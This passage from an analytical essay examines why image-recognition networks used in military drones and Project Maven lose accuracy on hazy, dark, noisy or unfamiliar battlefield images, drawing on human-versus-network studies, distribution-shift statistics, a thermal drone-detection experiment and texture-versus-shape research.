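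Analysts of satellite and reconnaissance pictures use a separate system, the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS). Leachtenauer (2003), in *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited*, traces the split between the two communities back to the 1950s. The scale runs from 0 to 9, and a trained analyst rates a picture by the hardest listed task it would support. On the scale for visible light, a picture rated 1 lets an analyst detect a medium-sized port, one rated 6 shows the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck, and one rated 9 shows the truck's registration number. The rating describes the whole picture, so a tank under trees may be invisible even in an image with a high rating.

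All these measures assume a human viewer. Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers (2001) explain in *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* that the Army's infrared model predicts how well a group of observers will do, and individuals can differ widely. In a 1969 test that Sjaardema and colleagues cite, individual scores for recognising letters and numbers ranged from 50 to 97 per cent. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs also point out that a dim display makes it harder for the eye to tell shades of grey apart. A dim display doesn't affect a network, because the network reads the pixel values directly.

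For the same reason, the measures don't predict how well a network will do. They contain no term for training, and two networks trained differently can give different answers for the same image. They also aren't estimates of the Bayes error, because they combine the limits of the image with those of the eye. A direct comparison would plot a network's accuracy against distance alongside the human curve, but *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization* (2024) reports a lack of published distance data for AI detectors. In that civilian study, 11 people searched 150 near-infrared and thermal images for towers. Their results broadly followed the TTP curve but fell short of it where the formula predicted almost certain detection, probably because lamp posts and telephone poles confused them.

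### People compared with networks

Since the Bayes error of real photographs is unknown, researchers often use people as a stand-in for the best possible classifier. If people can name an object that a network gets wrong, the image must have contained enough information to identify it.

Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam of Arizona State University ran two such comparisons with civilian photographs, adding either blur or random noise at five strengths. In the harder test, reported in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), they recruited 15 people online to sort dogs into ten breeds, with unlimited time and example pictures to consult. People and networks did about equally well on clean images, but on distorted images people were far more accurate than networks trained only on clean ones. Fine-tuning the networks on distorted images raised their accuracy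 but left it well below the human level.

The easier test used eight classes that are simple to tell apart, such as flamingos and elephants. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, showed each picture to eight people for only a tenth of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move. People again did much better than networks trained on clean images. This time, networks fine-tuned on distorted images came close to human accuracy, except at the strongest distortions. (Robert Geirhos and colleagues ran a similar comparison in the same year, without this fine-tuning.)

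Both experiments support the claim that degraded images retain useful information, and together they show how much the result depends on the task. Dodge and Karam suggest that colour alone may have been enough to recognise the easy classes. A flamingo, for example, still looks pink under heavy blur. Dog breeds differ in finer ways, which makes them a closer match for vehicle types. The remaining gap between people and networks on dog breeds means either that the fine-tuning was inadequate or that networks of that design could not use the information people used. People also have years of experience with blurred and grainy views, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the human visual system's design from that of its training.

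For blocked views, the gap is smaller. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, compared people with networks on 23 classes, mostly animals, in a study that the US Army's C5ISR Center funded. Twenty people labelled images in which other objects hid part of the target. The best network was Swin, a vision transformer, which had trained on blended pairs of unobstructed images:

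| Share of the object hidden | People | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Up to half | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| More than half | 80.0% | 77.2% |

From the clear images to the most heavily blocked ones, the network's accuracy fell by 16.8 percentage points and people's fell by 14.7. People did nearly as much worse as the network, as one would expect if the obstructions had removed information from many of the images. The figures can't prove this, because people and networks could instead share a weakness.

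How far the network fell behind people depended on the pattern of the obstruction. Kassaw and colleagues covered objects with grey boxes, grids or slanting lines, and asked a few more people to label them. The network nearly matched people at the heaviest levels of boxes, but fell about nine points further behind with grids and lines. Small, scattered squares also hurt the network more than large ones. Swin's patches measure about 4 by 4 pixels, and the researchers suspect that small obstructions contaminate most of them, while large ones cover some completely and leave others clean. Van Woerden and colleagues' results for military vehicles behind simulated rain and snow are consistent with this. People could still label objects seen through scattered gaps, which shows that the gaps held useful information, so a better model might recover some of the accuracy lost to foliage and netting.

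These numbers don't transfer directly to the dusk frame. Kassaw and colleagues excluded blurred images and any target smaller than 10,000 pixels, about 18 times the size of the distant vehicle. They also dropped the vehicle and boat classes for lack of unobstructed examples. The networks in all three studies are old for the field, and the newest, Swin, dates from 2021. A current model might close the gap or even reverse it.

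### What success and failure prove

Correct answers from human viewers prove that an image still holds the needed information only if two conditions are met. The viewers must consistently do better than chance, since someone guessing among eight classes will be right about one time in eight. They must also rely on the image alone. An operator who watched a tank drive into the tree line ten minutes earlier, or whose briefing mentioned tanks in the area, may name it correctly from a frame that shows only speckle. Even when both conditions are met, the result applies only to the question the viewers answered. People who can tell a flamingo from an elephant through heavy noise have not shown that the difference between two tanks would remain visible through the same noise.

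When people can't identify an object, the image may still hold the answer, because they may be tired, untrained or unable to see faint contrasts. In the dog-breed test, Dodge and Karam found images that a network classified correctly and at least 90 per cent of people got wrong, though with ten breeds to choose from, some of the network's correct answers may have been lucky guesses. In the tower study, an AI detector was more accurate than people at long range in thermal images. Its training data were limited, and other detectors might do better still.

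Software given the location to check and the expected brightness of the trees could be right 92 per cent of the time about whether the hazy dusk frame contains a vehicle, even though a soldier might reasonably report that nothing is there. A network that misses the vehicle may well have room to improve. If it names the wrong type of vehicle, an evaluator has little reason to blame the training, because the haze has left almost nothing in the image to distinguish one type from another.

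## How battlefield images differ from training images

When a poor image still shows the vehicle, the training explanation depends on its second premise, that battlefield images differ from the images the model learned from. Any two photographs differ in some way, so statisticians make the premise more precise by comparing how often each kind of image occurs in training and in use.

### What can shift

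Let *x* stand for an image and *y* for its correct label. Training images and their labels come from a distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of each combination. In use, images and labels follow another distribution, *q*(*x*, *y*). Distribution shift means that *p* and *q* differ. Each of them splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) *p*(*x* | *y*)

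As before, the bar means "given". Three of these factors have a named kind of shift:

- Covariate shift is a change in the images, *p*(*x*), while each image still implies the same label. A model trained at noon meets darker pictures at dusk, but a dark picture of a tank is still a picture of a tank.
- Label shift is a change in how common each class is, *p*(*y*). Tanks might make up half the vehicles in a training set and one in a hundred on a real road.
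- Concept shift is a change in what a given image implies about its label, *p*(*y* | *x*). A clear picture of a T-72 tank might mean "enemy" in one army's training set, but in Ukraine both sides drive T-72s.

Label shift is the easiest to correct. Suppose a well-calibrated model was trained on equal numbers of tanks and lorries, and scores a vehicle at 0.80 for "tank". If only one vehicle in a hundred is a tank where the drone is flying, the score should be about 0.04. Anyone who knows the new frequencies can calculate the corrected score without retraining the network.

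A change in the images is harder to correct. Training minimises the average loss under *p*, but an army wants a low average loss under *q*. If only *p*(*x*) has changed, the two are related as follows:

average loss in use = average over training images of [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)] × loss

In principle, then, engineers can keep the old images and give more weight to the ones that resemble the new conditions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training images show jungle, but half the images in use will show it. Each jungle image gets a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5. This works, but the weighted set is equivalent to only about 396 equally weighted images, by a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares.

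Now suppose that none of the 10,000 images shows snow. For a snowy image, *p*(*x*) is zero, so the formula divides by zero. In practice, the engineers have no snowy image to give extra weight to, so training never corrects the network's mistakes on snow, whatever weights they choose. Its behavior on snow depends on how the patterns it learned from sand carry over.

### How haze changes what a picture means

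Haze and darkness look like pure changes in the images, and when they are mild they mostly are. Heavy degradation also changes *p*(*y* | *x*), because scenes that used to look different now produce the same picture. Take small patches of a drone frame, one in ten of which contains a vehicle, and ask what it means when a patch looks flat and grey:

| | Clear air | Thick haze |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle patches that look flat and grey | 1% | 90% |
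| Empty patches that look flat and grey | 50% | 95% |
| Chance that a flat grey patch contains a vehicle | 0.2% | 9.5% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern is general. A network that learned the clear-air probabilities perfectly would give a flat grey patch a 0.2 per cent chance of containing a vehicle, which is more than 40 times too low in haze. Reweighting the clear images cannot correct this, because their labels give the wrong probability for the same patch in haze. A network that processes the whole frame could detect the haze and adjust, but only if its training included hazy frames with correct labels.

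The true figure in haze, 9.5 per cent, is close to the 10 per cent that someone would guess without looking at the image. As degradation removes evidence from the image, the best answer depends more on how common vehicles are, so a mistake about class frequencies causes more error on a hazy evening than at noon.

### Poor pictures and unfamiliar scenes

A grainy picture of a familiar tank and a sharp picture of an unfamiliar one are both new values of *x* in the formulas, but explaining failures on grainy images requires separating the two cases. In a shift of image quality, the scene resembles those in the training set but the camera records it badly. In a shift of content, the scene itself is new because the background, the viewing angle, or the type or condition of the object has changed. The US Air Force had trouble with viewing angle when it tested a missile-finding model. One way to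 tell the two shifts apart is to imagine the picture a perfect camera would take from the same place at the same moment. The problem is quality if that picture would look like the training images, and content if it would still look strange.

Snow can be either. Falling snow veils the target, while snow on the ground changes the background and may cover half the hull.

A drop in accuracy also has two parts, and the headline figure never separates them. Let *A* be the accuracy of the old model on the old kind of image, *C* its accuracy on the new kind, and *B* the accuracy on the new kind of a model that trained on it. Then:

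*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*)

The first part is the extra difficulty of the new images, which remains even after suitable training. The second is the performance lost because the training images differ from the new ones. Only the second part supports the training explanation, and measuring it requires *B*, which armies rarely publish.

### Maven in the jungle and the snow

The fullest public account of such drops in the field concerns Project Maven and comes from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who published a book on the programme in 2026. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that she conducted hundreds of interviews, that the programme's budget is classified, and that it has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. He also suggests that readers might wonder whether some sources gave her a curated view. Outsiders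 therefore can't check her accuracy figures, though officials who wanted to flatter the programme probably wouldn't have volunteered them.

The models were weak even before any shift in the images. Maven's team first deployed them in Somalia in 2017, where the software judged each video frame separately. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson explained that an object might be boxed in one frame but not the next, so the boxes flickered and distracted the analysts. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, the software labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia, and a year later in Afghanistan it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. It also had early successes, including a live raid in which an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, but Kraus reports that more than half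 of the detections in that period were wrong.

The models improved in Afghanistan and then failed in the Philippines. *Point, click, destroy* reports a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan, where people walked across dusty yellow ground rather than in front of jungle. In The Wire China's *Katrina Manson on How AI is Changing the Nature of War* (2026), Manson said that accuracy in the Philippines fell to 30 per cent or lower because the objects were different and the background was largely green.

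Neither source makes clear whether these figures measure recall or precision. The 40-point drop is *A* − *C*, and no *B* has been published. People are harder to find in jungle than in open desert, because leaves cover part of the body and dark green clothing has little contrast with dark green trees. So some of the drop would probably have remained after training on Philippine footage.

In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the models had not been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. They failed to recognise tanks and couldn't tell intact ones from those whose turrets had been blown off, so they were no use for assessing battle damage. The second failure may have been caused by missing classes as well as unfamiliar images. A model that has a class for "tank" but not for "destroyed tank" has no correct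 label for a burnt-out hull, however sharp the image.

US forces responded by collecting more satellite imagery, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. They called Microsoft and Amazon's cloud company, AWS, and had them retrain the models overnight. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores, which had fallen to between 10 and 30 per cent, "started to come back up", but that this took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

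This recovery is the best field evidence for the training explanation, because the scores rose when the training images changed, while the war and the tanks stayed the same. But Manson gives no final score, so the size of *B* is still unknown, and the new images may not have been the only cause. *Point, click, destroy* reports that more than 1,500 algorithms were cut to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, and discarding the worst models would have raised the average score without any retraining. Long after it arrived in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, which would come to 1,000 false alarms over an area of ten kilometres by ten.

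To prepare its models for use at sea, Maven's team began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels. It later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson nevertheless told The Wire China that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". One cause she gave clearly involves image quality. On a drone boat with a single camera, even a drop of spray on the lens can stop the system from tracking a ship continuously. More training might help a network ignore a drop beside the ship, but the boat needs a second lens if the drop covers the ship.

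### Cheap cameras over Ukraine

Euromaidan Press's March 2025 summary, *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*, says that most of Ukraine's small attack drones carry low-resolution cameras, which limit their guidance software. The commander of a National Guard drone unit called his tests inconclusive because the software could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background. He found summer especially difficult. Developers claimed an 80 per cent hit rate, and the commander replied that a skilled pilot with good equipment could do as well.

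Homeland Security Newswire's mid-2025 article *Why Ukraine's AI Drones Aren't a Breakthrough Yet* also lists poor camera quality among the problems, along with moving targets and inconsistent software. Soldiers told its author that the software struggled among hills and forests and worked best on flat, open ground. Better hardware was available but expensive, and one soldier said he would rather have three standard drones than one with AI on board.

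A cheap camera records little detail of distant vehicles. Suppose it has 640 pixels across a 90-degree view. At 500 metres, the picture is a kilometre wide, and an armoured vehicle just over seven metres long covers about five pixels, compared with 23 at 100 metres. At the longer range, the problem is as much missing information as unfamiliar images, so collecting more training pictures would do little to help.

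Newer reports are more favourable, although they don't measure accuracy either. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), from late October, says that dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small drone whose software takes control for the last 500 metres of the flight. Its designer, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, also makes thermal cameras. In Martyshchenko's Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, no operator needed"), an enthusiastic user says the AI marks targets a kilometre away that the pilot may not even see. A vehicle at that distance would be two pixels long with the cheap camera in the calculation, so if the claim is accurate, the drone must have had a narrower view or a better sensor. The 2025 complaints about cameras probably no longer describe the best Ukrainian drones, but these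 reports don't show that the complaints are out of date for the cheapest ones.

Some upgrades that improve image quality also make battlefield images differ from training images. Večernji list's *Pogledajte novo modernizirano oružje Ukrajine*, citing the Kyiv Post, reports that the manufacturer Ukrspecsystems has added software modes for fog, dusk and low light to the cameras of reconnaissance drones. The modes give pilots a clearer picture, but they also change the contrast, so a detector trained on the old output could do better or worse.

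The perfect-camera test sorts the field cases as follows:

| Case | What changed | Would a perfect camera have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Maven in the Philippines | Background and objects | A little at most |
| Tanks without turrets | Condition of the object | No |
| Snow in Ukraine | Background, perhaps also falling snow | Unclear |
| Spray on a drone boat's lens | Image quality | Yes |
| Low-resolution cameras on attack drones | Image quality | Yes |
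| Attack drones in woodland and in summer | Background and blocked views | A little at most |

Maven's percentages all come from the first three rows. There are only descriptions for the spray and the cheap cameras. The drop from 70 to 30 per cent is therefore a figure about jungle, although people cite it as evidence that military AI can't handle poor images. It shows that a change in the images can sharply reduce a model's accuracy, but graininess may have played no part in the drop.

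### What happens when only the camera changes

Better-controlled evidence comes from a civilian laboratory. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, studied software that watches for drones near sites such as power stations and airports. Working at the German Aerospace Center, they trained the same detector, a large version of the widely used YOLOv8, from scratch on different public collections of thermal video, then tested each trained copy on all the collections. The table gives mAP, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.25, a lenient threshold that suits tiny targets:

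| Training images | Tested on CST | Tested on Hamburg2 | Tested on LRDDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.010 |
| Hamburg2 | 0.291 | 0.685 | 0.002 |
| LRDDv3 | 0.426 | 0.746 | 0.418 |

Here *B* is available, so the drops can be split into two parts. The detector trained on CST fell from 0.747 on CST to 0.010 on LRDDv3. A detector trained on LRDDv3 itself reached only 0.418. So about 0.33 of the drop reflects how hard LRDDv3 is, at least with the training images it offers, and 0.41 comes from the shift between datasets. At the chosen confidence threshold, the CST detector missed 99.9 per cent of the drones in LRDDv3.

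LRDDv3 differs from the other two in both quality and content. Its images come from a camera on a drone and show temperatures in artificial colours, while the others use shades of grey. Lenhard and colleagues suspect that the colours contributed, but can't separate their effect from that of the scenes.

Shift doesn't always lower accuracy. Two detectors that had never trained on Hamburg2 did better on it than the one that had. Hamburg2's training frames show a harbour and its test frames show a university campus, so even its own detector faced new scenes. When Lenhard and colleagues required a tighter overlap between predicted and labelled boxes, Hamburg2's detector did better than the other two, partly because it had learned how Hamburg2's annotators drew their boxes. A larger training set didn't always help either. The detector trained on LRDDv3's 18,460 frames did better on CST than the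 one trained on Hamburg2's 49,741.

Hamburg2 also comes close to isolating the effect of the camera, because two thermal cameras filmed the same flights at the same sites. One, made by FLIR, records 640 by 480 pixels, and the other, made by InfraTec, records 1,024 by 768. On the FLIR test frames, a detector trained on InfraTec images scored 0.614, almost the same as one trained on FLIR images, which scored 0.625. On the InfraTec frames, the FLIR-trained detector scored only 0.459, against 0.690 for the InfraTec-trained one.

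Moving from the more detailed camera to the less detailed one barely lowered the score, while moving the other way lowered it by a third. This is the opposite of what would be expected if models failed mainly because they were trained on clear pictures and then given unclear ones. Changing the camera can seriously hurt performance even when the sites and targets stay the same, but the drop doesn't simply follow the loss of detail. The two cameras also had different viewpoints, lenses and processing, so resolution may not explain the asymmetry.

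Processing inside the camera can make a detector fail from one frame to the next. Thermal cameras usually compress a wide range of sensor readings into 256 shades of grey, and many readjust the conversion for every frame. In one FLIR sequence, the contrast of the whole image changed abruptly, and the detector lost a drone it had been following, although the drone was still visible. The recording system had also printed characters on the image, which the detector mistook for drones.

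Seven versions of the detector, all trained on CST, scored between 0.648 and 0.759 on CST's test frames. When one version was trained on different sets of images, its scores ranged from 0.131 to 0.747. For these detectors, the training images affected the score far more than the version did, as expected under the training explanation.

Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for other misses in the same study. Scenes with buildings made up 43 per cent of CST's training frames, yet the detector missed 64 per cent of the drones in such scenes. Scenes with water made up only 9 per cent of the frames, but the detector missed just 12 per cent of the drones there. Drones close to the temperature of their background made up over half of all labelled drones, yet the detector missed 65 per cent of them, compared with 38 per cent of the rest. A cluttered wall or a lack of thermal contrast makes a drone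 hard to find even for a detector that has seen thousands of examples, though clutter, contrast and drone size often vary together, and Lenhard and colleagues could not fully isolate any one of them.

### Why suitable training images are scarce

Collecting images from the new conditions can remedy a shift, but much of the film that armies constantly shoot never becomes training data. When Maven began, the team had access to several years of drone video, but Manson told The Wire China that it was old, sat in cupboards and would not work with current systems. A large part of the project was persuading military organisations to let the team collect their footage. The US Navy wiped the hard drives of its P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft after every mission, and *Point, click, destroy* reports that the navy resisted before the team obtained such data.

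Secrecy further limits the supply of training images. For the demonstration that won approval for Maven, a start-up trained a model for $120,000, and Kraus notes that it used unclassified drone videos. Civilian researchers can share their images and find each other's mistakes, but few people are allowed to see an army's best images of enemy equipment.

Training images are scarcest for the most important targets. No one had a large collection of images of tanks without turrets before a war produced such tanks, and a rival navy doesn't make its newest ships available to photograph in every kind of weather. One US defence official told Manson that the United States watches China's armed forces "all the time", partly to get training data.

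Someone then has to label the pictures. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent. Some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried several companies, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million labelling contract. Civilian collections contain errors too. Lenhard and colleagues found missing labels and boxes that barely touched the drone they were supposed to mark.

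Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, accepted these limits and fielded the models early. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor pushed minimally tested systems into real wars because he thought they couldn't improve any other way. In statistical terms, he was sampling from *q*. As a result, soldiers worked with unreliable software in the meantime.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukraine's manufacturers train small models on small datasets and retrain them quickly as the battlefield changes. A small dataset covers fewer conditions, so unfamiliar images will probably appear sooner, but the manufacturers can also replace the model more quickly.

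Raw footage is no longer the main shortage, at least for the vehicles and landscapes of the war in Ukraine. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported in June that Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of footage from the war to train models for drones. At 30 frames per second, that is 54 billion frames. Labelling just one frame per minute would mean labelling 30 million.

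Labels for the worst images will stay scarce for longer. To label the hazy dusk frame correctly, an annotator has to know that a vehicle was there, and the frame alone may not show it. Annotators tend to leave targets they can't make out unmarked, and some of the thermal collections exclude barely visible drones. If annotators skip the vehicle but the frame stays in the training set, the vehicle counts as background in the loss, and the network learns to ignore the faint shapes that an army would most like it to find.

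## What a network learns from clean images

The third step of the training explanation is that a network trained on clear images may rely on details that degradation removes or distorts, even when the vehicle is still visible. To learn which details networks use, researchers remove one property of the image at a time or compare the numbers inside a network as the image gets worse.

### Why training favours fragile cues

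Training on clean images rewards a network for using any cue that helps predict the label, even one that is easily destroyed. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example in which researchers marked the correct answer on pictures of handwritten digits by the position of a single pixel. A network can score well on such pictures without learning the shape of any digit, but it then fails when the pixel is missing.

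Real cues differ less starkly. Suppose a network separates tanks from lorries by two measurements, one of surface texture and one of outline. Each averages +1 for tanks and −1 for lorries, with some random variation. In clean images the variation (standard deviation) is 0.25 for texture and 0.5 for outline. The best rule weights each measurement by one over its variation squared, so it gives texture four times the weight of outline. Now let noise raise the variation of the texture measurement to 2 and leave the outline alone. If tanks and lorries are equally common, the error rates are:

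| Weights learned from | Errors on clean images | Errors on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | almost 0% | 27% |
| Noisy images | 1.7% | 2% |

These invented numbers illustrate the third step. The noisy images hold enough information for 98 per cent accuracy, but the network trained on clean images misclassifies more than a quarter of them because it puts most of its weight on the measurement that noise has corrupted.

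Photographs offer plenty of such cues. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested a network that processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without relating one patch to another. On ImageNet, a civilian collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its five best guesses included the correct class 70 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an ordinary network. Yin and colleagues trained networks on photographs from which they had filtered out nearly all the coarse structure or fine detail. The networks exceeded 50 per cent accuracy when trained on fine detail that people could hardly see, and 30 per cent when trained on pictures that looked like blobs of colour.

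### What blur and noise do to fine detail

Spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per pixel, is a standard measure of a detail's scale. The road wheels of the dusk vehicle repeat about every five pixels, so their frequency is about 0.2. The hull is 40 pixels long, roughly half a cycle of a pattern that repeats every 80 pixels, so its frequency is about 0.0125.

A motion smear of length *L* multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats every *p* pixels, in the direction of the smear, by:

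|sin(π*L*/*p*)| / (π*L*/*p*)

The 33-millisecond exposure in the dusk example smeared each point over 6.3 pixels. By this formula, the wheels keep 18 per cent of their contrast and the hull keeps 99 per cent.

Noise leaves fine detail in the image but makes it hard to pick out. Random speckle is equally strong, on average, at every frequency, while the patterns in natural photographs are strongest at low frequencies. As a rough rule, their strength is inversely proportional to frequency, so patterns at the scale of the wheels are about 16 times weaker than those at the scale of the hull. Noise as strong as the wheel patterns would still be much weaker than the hull patterns.

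Haze, however, reduces the contrast of every pattern by the same factor, so the coarse patterns, which are the strongest, change most in brightness.

Yin and colleagues measured which frequencies matter to a network by adding faint wave patterns of equal strength to test images, one at a time, and counting the errors. Networks with ordinary training were sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with added noise were much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones, and they were less accurate in fog and low contrast. Noise training apparently had these effects because it made the networks rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure.

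Frequency doesn't explain everything, though. The same researchers trained a network on artificial noise that had the same strength at each frequency as simulated fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent. One likely reason is that fog weakens the patterns already in the picture, while noise adds unrelated ones.

### Texture or shape

Geirhos and colleagues tested which cues people and networks use by making pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, their answer matched the shape 96 per cent of the time. The answer from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, matched the texture 78 per cent of the time.

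The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A network of the same design, trained on these pictures, chose shape 81 per cent of the time. The experiment also makes it possible to separate the effect of image difficulty from the effect of training, which was not possible with the field reports about Maven. The ordinary network's five best guesses included the right class for 92.9 per cent of ordinary photographs but only 16.4 per cent of repainted ones. The network trained on repainted photographs reached 79.0 per cent on repainted ones. Of the 76.5-point drop, 13.9 points therefore reflect the greater difficulty of repainted pictures and 62.6 reflect training.

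Drone cameras don't produce repainted images, but the shape-trained network also beat the ordinary one on images with random noise or low contrast, which neither had trained on. Both networks received the same distorted images, so missing information can't explain the difference. The shape-trained network did worse than the ordinary one on blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the repainted pictures contained too much fine detail and taught it to depend on sharp edges.

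Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the interpretation. In the original test, the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, so texture filled more of the image. The skin also contained pieces of outline, and people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert and colleagues also cite later work in which training on repainted images improved robustness, but not because of a preference for shape.

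Their own test removes one property at a time. They smoothed away surface texture in some images, and cut others into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the arrangement of parts. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and networks kept:

| | Texture smoothed | Pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 27.6% |
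| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 61.8% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 75.8% |

The older network depended most on what the researchers call local shape, the arrangement of parts within a small area. With a better training recipe, the same design kept more than twice as much of its performance after shuffling, and CLIP came close to human performance on both tests. The networks probably rely on texture more than the figures suggest, because the smoothing filter left about half of the fine detail in place.

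For a distant vehicle, the dispute matters less than it seems. Each shuffled piece was about 37 pixels wide, nearly the length of the whole vehicle at dusk. A wheel on that vehicle counts as shape, but it is only a few pixels across, so blur and noise destroy it as easily as they destroy texture.

Networks may rely more on texture when they are trained on images taken from above. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five collections of aerial and satellite photographs, and it relied on texture more than networks trained on everyday or medical images did. However, many of the classes were types of land, such as fields and housing, which are largely defined by texture. A model trained to detect vehicles in satellite images might behave differently.

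Newer results vary with the model. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still favoured texture over shape on a small set of pictures where the two conflicted, and that guidance from text during training moved them towards shape. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), several recent transformers still carried enough information to separate objects from their backgrounds after the researchers randomised the textures. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one version of CLIP through training and found that its preference for texture and its sensitivity to noise both peaked early and then declined. That fits the third step, but many things change during training, and a correlation in one model can't show that the preference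 for texture caused the sensitivity to noise.

### Do current models still depend on fine detail?

The evidence on frequencies is just as mixed. According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), CLIP relies heavily on the lowest frequencies. So does DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels, but its much larger successor DINOv3 does not. A model that relies on low frequencies should have less trouble with speckle and more with uneven haze or lighting. But *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that vision-language models soon changed their answers when fine detail was removed, even though the coarse structure remained. The chosen answer's lead over the next most likely one shrank gradually before the answer changed, much as the dusk vehicle's score might fall from 0.91 towards the threshold.

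In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) challenge the older view more directly. They asked two families of vision-language models questions about images with 78 kinds of corruption. The models' confidence in the correct answer changed most when the corruption affected the same frequencies as the model's attention, and in three of four runs the corruptions with the highest frequencies did the least harm. Part of the disagreement is over the term "high frequency", since much of what earlier researchers called high frequency falls into this study's middle bands. In one of the two image sets, the attention maps were only 12 by 16 patches, too coarse to show which details a model used inside a patch. Answering "is there a cup?" is also easier than drawing a tight box around a small vehicle.

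*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. The order of training can matter too. In *FastDINOv2* (2025), a curriculum that started with coarse structure made a model more robust at most frequencies but less robust in one band. An army therefore has to test its own detector, and can't assume that it depends on fine detail just because ResNet-50 did in 2018.

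### A dark image inside the network

Darkness can defeat a network even if it has learned a sound cue. Each layer computes many numbers, called features, and most networks rescale them to keep them in a steady range, a step called normalisation. Many convolutional networks store the average and spread of each feature during training and continue to use those values afterwards:

normalised value = (feature − stored average) / stored spread

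A function called a rectifier often follows, which replaces every negative number with zero.

Suppose a feature has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2 over the training images. In a dark image, its value at the vehicle is 0.15. The network normalises this to (0.15 − 0.5) / 0.2 = −1.75, and the rectifier turns it into zero. But 0.15 is high for this image, where the feature has an average of 0.1 and a spread of 0.05. Normalised with those figures, the value would be +1 and would pass through the rectifier unchanged.

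The trees have the dark image's average value of 0.1, so they come out at −2 and also become zero. The next layer therefore receives the same number for the vehicle and the trees, even though the camera recorded a difference. By the data-processing inequality, no later layer can recover that difference from this feature, although other features may still carry it.

This affects some designs more than others. YOLOv8, the detector in the German thermal-camera study, replaces the rectifier with a smoother function that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. In the example, it would give −0.26 for the vehicle and −0.24 for the trees, a difference of 0.02, compared with 0.73 using the image's own average and spread. Vision transformers usually calculate the average and spread from each image, which avoids this fault. Convolutional networks can do something similar if engineers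 re-estimate the stored values while the network is in use, which is a form of test-time adaptation.

### Blocked patches and spoiled patches

A vision transformer has a different weak point. It gives every patch a relevance score *s* and draws information from each in proportion to exp(*s*), so it can nearly ignore a patch with a low score. Suppose an image has 400 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a nearby vehicle fills 40 of them. Clear vehicle patches score 3, and background or fully blocked patches score 0. If something spoils part of every vehicle patch, let their scores fall to 1. The share of attention that goes to patches still showing some of the vehicle is then:

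| State of the 40 vehicle patches | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| All clear | 69% |
| 10 blocked, 30 clear | 62% |
| All partly spoiled | 23% |

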